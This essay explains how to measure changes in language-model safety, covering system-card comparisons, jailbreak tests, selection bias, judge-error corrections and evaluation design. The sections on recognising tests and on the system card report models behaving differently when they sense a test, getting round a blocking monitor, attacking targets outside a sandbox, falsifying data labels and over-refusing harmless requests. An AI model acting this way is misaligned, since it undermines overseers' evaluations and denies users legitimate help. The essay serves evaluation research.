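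Repeating an unaltered prompt can be about as effective as a sophisticated attack. In one study, Llama 2 7B received 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts drew at least one harmful response. An earlier study using the same prompts reported 31% with a single attempt, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.

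The same problem could arise between two system cards if a developer allowed ten attempts per prompt in the first and only one in the second. The developer could then report a large fall in the harmful-output rate even if the model had not changed.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An appendix adds two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. One of the main tests uses difficult conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic and measures the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI runs this test without safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block harmful answers, so the score measures the model rather than the whole product. The score is self-labelled, because OpenAI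 writes the policies and supplies the graders.

Comparing this score with one from an earlier card is risky. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI called the main metric "not unsafe" and described it as a check on the model's output, without mentioning actions. The name GPT-5.6 Sol also covers two models, one from July and one from August. OpenAI tested the safety of the August version at its lowest reasoning setting, which it says reflects most use. The Astra card warns that policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones.

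Figures can change even within one card. One test measures how often a model tries to get round a second model that has blocked its command. The original card gave a rate of 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI slightly updated the test, and less than three weeks later the appendix gave 7.3%. Some of the increase may be random variation. A reader who combined figures from the two versions could mistake the increase for a change in the model.

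The most reliable comparisons use results that OpenAI reports side by side for the same test. Some failure rates in the table are 100% minus the published score, which assumes that the biology scores are percentages of responses.

| Test and type of failure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, high-risk biology: unsafe help | 88.5% | 94.2% | 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks, severe biology: unsafe help | 87.9% | 89.7% | 1.8% |
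| Jailbreaks, moderate violence: unsafe help | 77.7% | 78.4% | 5.3% |
| Jailbreaks, severe violence: unsafe help | 62.0% | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| Jailbreaks, cybersecurity: unsafe help | 43.0% | 41.0% | 8.5% |
| Biology refusal test, severe requests: unsafe response | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Biology refusal test, dual-use requests: unsafe response | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Biology refusal test, harmless requests: over-refusal | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

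Dual-use requests have both legitimate and harmful applications. Prompts for the biology refusal test came from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, and OpenAI kept them out of training.

Astra gave far fewer unsafe responses than GPT-5.6 Sol in every row, but it refused twice as many harmless biology requests, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Astra improved on both safety and over-refusal compared with GPT-5.5, so it appears to have traded one for the other only when compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

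The mix of requests determines how much the extra refusals matter. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 biology requests are harmless, 100 are severe, and the rates in the table hold. GPT-5.6 Sol would give about six unsafe responses and refuse 109 harmless requests. Astra would give almost no unsafe responses but refuse 218 harmless requests. Astra would therefore refuse about 20 more harmless requests for each unsafe response avoided, which may well be worthwhile if the unsafe response could help someone make a biological weapon.

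OpenAI says that all its GPT-6 models handle harmful requests more safely than earlier models and are less likely to refuse harmless ones. But it notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's high jailbreak scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. In the biology refusal test, GPT-6 Luna refused 4.2% of harmless requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The choice of prompts can also change which model scores better. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the cybersecurity jailbreak test, but its average safety score was slightly lower on cybersecurity conversations from ordinary production chat (0.970 compared with 0.983).

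### Testing a new model on an old model's failures

OpenAI built its difficult conversations around its existing models' failures, as it did its mental-health tests, and this affects the comparison between models.

Suppose two identical models each have a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. A developer runs the first model once, keeps the roughly 100 prompts it failed, and runs the second model on those. The first model's recorded failure rate on this set is 100%, because the set contains only prompts it failed. The second model's rate is about 10%, so the developer would see a 90% reduction even though the models are the same. Running the first model again on the 100 prompts would also give about 10%.

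Real prompts differ in difficulty, so an old model will usually repeat some of its failures. Let q be its chance of failing on a given prompt, with mean m and variance V across the original set. A prompt enters the new test with probability q and then fails again with probability q. The old model's expected rate on a fresh run is therefore

E[q²] / E[q] = m + V/m.

In the example, V is zero and the rate returns to 10%. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts always fail and the other 950 fail about 5.3% of the time, the mean rate is still 10%, but a fresh run on the selected prompts gives about 53%. A developer can therefore measure how much of the fall comes from chance by running the old model again on the selected prompts.

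This does not remove the whole selection effect, because the prompts still target the old model's weaknesses. An equally weak new model with different weaknesses would do better on them, as in the earlier example of two models that share only half their failures.

The jailbreak results in the table have this second problem. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, and says the older models' poor results are expected. The fall from 94.2% to 2.7% on high-risk biology therefore doesn't show that Astra is 97% less vulnerable to jailbreaks in general.

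Training could also have prepared Astra for some of the prompts, because half came from an attacker that had supplied training data. The other half came from a held-out attacker. OpenAI publishes only a combined failure rate for each category, but even if all of Astra's failures were on the held-out half, its failure rate there would be 5.4% for high-risk biology and 17% for cybersecurity. Astra therefore also succeeded on most of the held-out attacker's prompts.

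Better evidence comes from attackers that adapt to each model. In OpenAI's multi-turn test, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its strategy, so the attacks do not depend on what worked against an older model. A model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks. Astra also beat earlier models on this test, whose attackers were held out from training and quite different from the training attackers. The improvement in robustness is therefore probably real, although the results on fixed prompts exaggerate its size.

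Resisting old attacks is also weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. When OpenAI searched for new techniques against Astra and its safeguards, it found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks.

### A fuller report on one change in training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) provides more of the information needed to interpret a safety improvement. The team, at OpenAI, tested a change in how the company trains models to handle risky requests.

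OpenAI's earlier training taught models to comply fully or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made their behaviour sensitive to wording. When a user asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a material used in fireworks, the model o3 gave detailed specifications. It refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

Safe-completion training rewards the model according to its answer instead. One reward model gives the response a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h on the same scale. The reward is

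r = h × s.

A response with a severe violation gets no points, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful refusal gets few. A response can gain helpfulness points by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative.

The researchers made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, but different types of safety training. The production comparison used o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with safe completions. The production models show what users received, but they also differ in their data and general ability, so only the controlled pair can isolate the effect of the new training.

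The main test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts, although it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

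Yuan and colleagues also graded the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response that offers only safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a point by switching from the first to the second. Because the grade covers only safe responses, the two models' averages also come from different sets of answers.

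#### How harmful the remaining failures were

A binary rate counts a vague hint and a complete set of instructions as one failure each. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a reasoning model grade unsafe responses for severity, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. They did not give this grader OpenAI's policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderately or highly harmful.

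These percentages can mislead without the overall failure rate. Suppose an old model gives 10 unsafe responses in 100 and a new model gives 20, with four severe in each case. The severe share of failures falls from 40% to 20%, but the number of severe responses stays the same. For the main set of prompts, Yuan and colleagues also plotted severity as a share of all responses, and severe failures became rarer on that measure too.

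#### Human reviewers

The researchers then randomly drew 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from the same pool. Three to five people reviewed each pair of responses, with the order randomised and without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated each response's safety on a four-point scale, and Yuan and colleagues counted the two lowest ratings as unsafe.

| Human judgement | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
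|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response unsafe | 13% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Response more helpful than the other model's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of responses with the lowest rating, "unsafe", fell by 33% in the controlled comparison and by 50% in the production one. When the reviewers weighed helpfulness and safety together, they also preferred the safe-completion models.

OpenAI wrote the policy, chose the prompts, trained the models and built the automatic graders. It also revised its policy on illicit behaviour as part of the change. Under the old policy, requests for advice or instructions about wrongdoing were grounds for refusal, while under the new one, the test is whether a response would materially help someone cause harm. If the automatic graders used the new policy, they scored o3 against a standard it had not been trained to meet.

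The human results reduce this concern because the reviewers never saw the policy and used their own judgement. They found a smaller safety difference of 5 percentage points between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, though on a different mix of prompts. The reviewers could still see each model's style even though the names were hidden, so a polite redirection may have seemed safer than it was. Outsiders would also need results on prompts that OpenAI did not select.

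### When a model recognises a test

A comparison can use the same prompts, settings and judge for both models and still mislead if one model is better at recognising tests. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 5% of difficult requests in ordinary use, but to only 0.5% when it recognises a test. If an old version recognises 10% of the test prompts, its measured rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 4.55%.

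If a new version recognises half of the test prompts as tests, its measured harmful-output rate is 2.75%. This is 40% lower than the old version's measured rate, even though both versions behave identically in ordinary use.

To predict how Astra would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue them with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work.

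OpenAI then excluded every task on which either model had shown such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the awareness it expressed does not explain the improvement. However, a model could recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Checks that depend on written reasoning may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

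OpenAI also tested the simulation's realism by showing a judge the real continuation of a task beside Astra's simulated one and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing to the judge, though not perfect.

OpenAI's card also summarises tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that studies deception by AI systems. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, this rose to 50.6%. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra often expressed awareness of being tested and Apollo tested it for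 only three days.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse, since a model that attacks only because it takes its targets to be simulated might behave better outside the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its actions.

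### What outside measurement adds

An outside evaluator can choose prompts and definitions that the developer did not. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with safeguards in place, and OpenAI reports the results with its own. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

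Like OpenAI's biology figures, these results show better handling of harmful requests and more over-refusal. But SecureBio found that Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests it should have refused, while OpenAI's own test found unsafe responses to 0.2% of severe requests and 3.0% of dual-use ones. The tests use different prompts and count different things. SecureBio counts refusals, and it noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that other responses can vary substantially in risk, so the 17.1% is not a harmful-output rate. Still, the gap shows how much a safety figure can depend on who designs the test.

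MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark withholds both its official test prompts and its judge from developers. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, had 24,000 prompts covering 12 categories of hazard. Half were public for practice, and the rest were hidden for the official test. A group of fine-tuned language models judged the responses. MLCommons graded most systems relative to a reference built from smaller open models. A system was graded "Good" if its violation rate was between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's, while the top grade, "Excellent", required a rate below 0.1%.

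Hidden prompts make it harder for a developer to train on the test, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether each prompt is really harmful. Version 1.0 used single messages, so it could not show whether a model would start producing harmful responses over a long conversation. The top grade requires a very accurate judge, since a completely harmless model would lose its "Excellent" if the judge wrongly flagged 0.2% of its responses. Grades relative to a reference can also change when the reference changes, so a comparison between successive models should use the same version of the benchmark and report the underlying violation rates.

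## Correcting a before-and-after comparison for judge error

When a judge makes different mistakes on two models' responses, an evaluator can correct the reported rates using human labels for some of the responses. If people label only the old model's responses, the correction can make the comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

### The correction formula

The rate p that a judge reports combines the harm it catches with its false alarms. Solving that relationship for the true rate r gives

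r = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge whether answers are correct. They count a correct answer as positive, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, but the algebra is the same when "positive" means harmful.

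The judge in the earlier tables has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. When the reported rate is 22%, the corrected rate is (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 20%, which is the true rate in that example.

The denominator, Youden's J, equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. Yang Gao's reported figures for four judges of HarmBench responses imply a J of about 0.81 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.52 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-3B. Correction would therefore turn an error of one percentage point in the reported rate into an error of 1.2 points with the HarmBench classifier and about 19 points with Qwen2.5-3B.

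### One set of labels for two models

Suppose preference training softens the tone of a model's harmful answers without making them rarer. The judge now misses more of them, but its specificity stays at 0.97.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Rate reported by the judge | 20.4% | 14.4% |
| Corrected with the old model's labels | 20.0% | 13.1% |
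| Corrected with labels from each model | 20.0% | 20.0% |

*Shared calibration* (fourth row) uses one calibration set for both models, while *separate calibration* (last row) uses a set from each model. Here, shared calibration increases the false improvement from 6.0 to 6.9 points, because it divides the difference by the old J of 0.87. A drop in sensitivity of this size is plausible, since it requires the judge to miss a third of the harmful answers it used to catch. Phi-3.5-mini missed 39% of the harmful answers it had caught before Yang Gao added a single refusal sentence.

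Fiedler derives the general error. In terms of harm, shared calibration shifts the new model's corrected rate by

(r × change in sensitivity − (1 − r) × change in specificity) / J,

where r is the new model's true rate and J is the judge's value on the old model. When harm is rare, 1 − r is close to 1, so a small change in specificity matters a great deal. Suppose that both models have a true rate of 2%, and that on the new model the judge's sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.92 while its specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.95. J is 0.87 for both models, but shared calibration puts the new model's rate at 4.3%, more than twice the true value.

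One labelled set could serve many models if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the formula still works when harm is more common in the calibration set than in the test set. A small change in sensitivity may also do little damage. If the true rate falls from 20% to 5% and sensitivity slips from 0.90 to 0.88, the measured fall is 13.2 percentage points, and shared calibration corrects it to 15.1, close to the true 15. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of a response may affect the judge's errors, and preference training often changes both.

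Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 percentage points. In one series, the judge's J was 0.3 on the first model and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the second. The error from shared calibration grew with the gap in J. At the widest gap, shared calibration gave estimates further from the true difference than the uncorrected judge did, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often.

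Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The questions test knowledge and reasoning rather than safety, but they have an answer key, so the correction can be checked exactly. For shared calibration, he used labels from Qwen only, treating it as an existing model and Gemma as its challenger. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's on the biology questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

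| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but both judges scored it lower, and shared calibration made that gap much wider. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's, so shared calibration counted many of the judge's mistakes as Gemma's. Separate calibration removed the confident error, but its intervals were too wide to be useful because J was only 0.09 for Mistral Large on Gemma's responses.

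Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing calibration. This check would have given a clear warning in biology, but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the 95% intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. As the 2% example shows, J can also stay the same while sensitivity and specificity change.

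Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied something closer to a before-and-after comparison, using 20 pairs of successive versions of a coding agent. The same three language models judged whether each version had fixed a set of real software problems, and their verdicts were compared with the results of the projects' own tests. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the change in success rate were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the estimate for the new version with labels from the old one raised the average error to 19.5 points.

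The judges accepted many failed fixes (between 40% and 66% for the median agent), so J was low and the correction magnified every error. They were also more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a stronger agent. In one comparison, the success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two judges.

Random error in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity contributes to such results, because the formula divides that error by J too. Li checked for this with expert labels on four web agents. Using one agent's labels to correct another raised the average comparison error from 4.3 to 6.7 points, while simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent showed no increase on average. Neither dataset concerns safety, and the software tests can be wrong. But the results show that a judge's error rates can change even when the judge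 stays the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average error directly, without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the model's responses, and the evaluator compares their rate with the judge's rate on the same sample. The difference then corrects the judge's rate on the much larger set that nobody labelled:

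corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate, both on the sample).

Suppose the judge marks 14.4% of 10,000 responses harmful. In a further random sample of 500, people mark 95 harmful (19.0%) and the judge marks 68 (13.6%). The judge's rate is 5.4 percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected rate is 14.4% + 5.4%, or 19.8%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

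corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. The best λ minimises the random error, and in the example it is about 0.7, which gives a corrected rate of 19.6%. If the judge is nearly useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes very unstable.

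Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has less random error than the formula in large samples when the labelled responses are a random sample of the responses under test. PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, and for yes-or-no labels it is as precise as any standard method can be in large samples. Fitting the true rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood is equally precise, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained version of that approach.

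Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. They treated a random tenth of the votes as known and used a language-model judge for the rest. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with the formula. Even with PPI++, the judges' labels seem to have helped very little. The 41 to 49 known votes in each sample would alone give an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the usual calculation.

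In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only correction that got the direction right. It used the same number of human labels as shared calibration, split between the two models. It put Gemma 14.9 points ahead with one judge and 13.7 with the other, but the true lead was 4.8 points. With twice as many labels, its intervals were narrower but excluded the true value for both judges.

The formula is better than PPI when the calibration set and the test have different shares of harmful responses. Suppose an evaluator makes half the calibration set harmful, to include enough harmful responses, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97. The judge flags 31.5% of this set, which is 18.5 points below the true 50%. PPI would add those 18.5 points to the 14.4% reported for the new model and estimate 32.9%, while the formula gives the true rate of 20%.

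*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage when comparing the formula with its own method. The researchers varied the share of positive cases in the calibration set from 30% to 70%, with 51% in the test set. The formula's average error stayed below 0.7 points, while their own method was off by as much as 14. An evaluator who knows how likely each response was to enter the labelled sample can still use PPI by weighting the labels accordingly.

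### Intervals that include calibration error

The usual margin of error for a percentage reflects only the number of responses the judge scored. A corrected rate is also uncertain because people labelled a limited number of responses. Lee and colleagues use a formula that includes both sources. If the judge scores n responses, and people have labelled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

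[p(1 − p)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²,

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The square root is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors on each side give a 95% interval. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels.

The next table shows this correction for the model whose harmful answers became softer in tone. The judge scores 10,000 responses from each version, and people label a separate random sample of 500, of which 100 are harmful. The estimates are what each method would give on average.

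| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20.4% ± 0.8 | 14.4% ± 0.7 |
| Formula, shared calibration | 20.0% ± 2.2 | 13.1% ± 2.0 |
| Formula, separate calibration | 20.0% ± 2.2 | 20.0% ± 4.3 |
| 500 human labels, no judge | 20.0% ± 3.5 | 20.0% ± 3.5 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 20.0% ± 1.9 | 20.0% ± 2.7 |

The results with the narrowest margins are wrong. Under shared calibration, the comparison would show a fall of 6.9 points with a margin of only 1.3, although nothing changed. This margin is narrower than the margin for either rate because both rates use the same estimates of the judge's errors. With PPI++ and separate labels, the margin for the difference is about 3.3 points, so a smaller true change could easily go undetected.

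After training, the formula is also less precise than the 500 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming the judge can score unlimited responses. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the formula improves on human labels only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 90%, the range narrows to between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

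A developer may only need to know whether the harmful-output rate is above some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for this. The test estimates the judge's errors from a small human-labelled set, then sets the cut-off for the judge's reported rate to account for the uncertainty in those estimates. It can therefore control how often it wrongly certifies a model as below the limit.

#### Pairing the models by prompt

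When both models answer the same prompts, the analysis should pair their answers by prompt. Some prompts draw harmful answers from almost any model, and pairing removes much of that variation. With 500 prompts and a true harmful-output rate of 20% for each model, the margin of error for the difference in human-labelled rates is about 5.0 points if the analysis treats the answers as unrelated. If the models' results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces it to 3.5 points.

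Fiedler calculates the interval with a paired bootstrap. The bootstrap draws prompts at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original test. It keeps both models' answers to each prompt, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Each repeat also redraws the calibration set, to include the uncertainty from the labels. If a model answered each prompt several times, all of those answers should stay together, since they are not independent.

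Judges may save less human labelling in a paired comparison, because they are most useful for estimating variation between prompts and pairing has already removed much of that variation. With 80 labelled tasks in Li's coding study, adding the judge to a paired comparison made the interval only 5% narrower.

### When harm is rare

If 300 independent trials produce no harmful output, as in the earlier example, the true rate could still be about 1%. When no harm is found, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful output. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts do not count as 300 independent trials, because a prompt that draws a safe answer once will often do so again.

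The limit is higher when a judge checks the responses. If the judge catches 60% of harmful responses and flags none of the 300, the limit on the true rate is about 1.7%.

Comparing two low rates takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 4,700 correctly labelled responses from each model if the samples are independent. Using a judge does not greatly reduce the number of human labels needed at rates this low. With PPI++ and a very large judged set, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 can make 500 human labels as informative as about 630 when the true rate is 1%, compared with about 2,000 when it is 20%.

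The main difficulty with the formula is estimating specificity precisely enough. If people label 500 harmless responses and estimate the judge's specificity at 97%, the margin of error is 1.5 points, which is three times as large as a true harmful-output rate of 0.5%. People can avoid much of this problem by reading every response the judge flags and sampling the rest, as described earlier.

### A full measurement design

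These steps give a before-and-after comparison that outsiders can interpret. The order matters because each step limits the choices an evaluator could make after seeing the results.

1. Fix the definition and the prompts before generating any responses. The definition should say how to treat partial answers and how many attempts each prompt gets, since either choice can change the rate several-fold. The prompts should not come from the old model's failures, which would favour the new model. This step costs expert time. It also means that if a new type of harm turns up halfway through, the evaluator has to measure it separately.

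2. Generate fresh responses from both models, with the same prompts and settings and several attempts per prompt. Stored responses from the old model may come from different settings, and a paired analysis needs both models to answer the same prompts. The cost is mostly computing time, but the developer also has to keep the old model in working order.

3. Choose a held-out judge and freeze its version, instructions and threshold. Otherwise a change in the judge could look like a change in the model, as happened with Perspective. Re-scoring a fixed set of old responses will show whether the judge has changed, but Li points out that it cannot reveal new errors on the new model's responses. Freezing the judge also has a price, because switching to a better one means scoring everything again.

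4. Mix the two models' responses and hide which model wrote each one before people label them. Someone who knows that a response came from the "safer" model may give it the benefit of the doubt. This costs very little, but it works imperfectly because labellers may recognise a model's style. Asking them afterwards to guess the source of each response would show how well the blinding worked.

5. Have people label a random sample of responses from each model, on the same prompts. This is usually the most expensive step. In the tests for *Causal Judge Evaluation*, trusted labels cost about 16 times as much as the judge's scores. Separate samples of full size need twice as many labels as shared calibration, but Fiedler's PPI++ results show that dividing the original number between the models can already be better than sharing. The evaluator should publish sensitivity, specificity and J for each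 model, with intervals. If J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim, and warns against picking whichever correction gives the most favourable answer.

6. Report the harmful-output rate together with over-refusal, for both models and with intervals, because a model can lower the first by refusing more. Over-refusal needs its own harmless prompts, judge and human labels. If the budget covers only 1,000 labels, an evaluator can use 250 per model for each measure instead of spending all of them on harm. The intervals for harm would then be about 40% wider.
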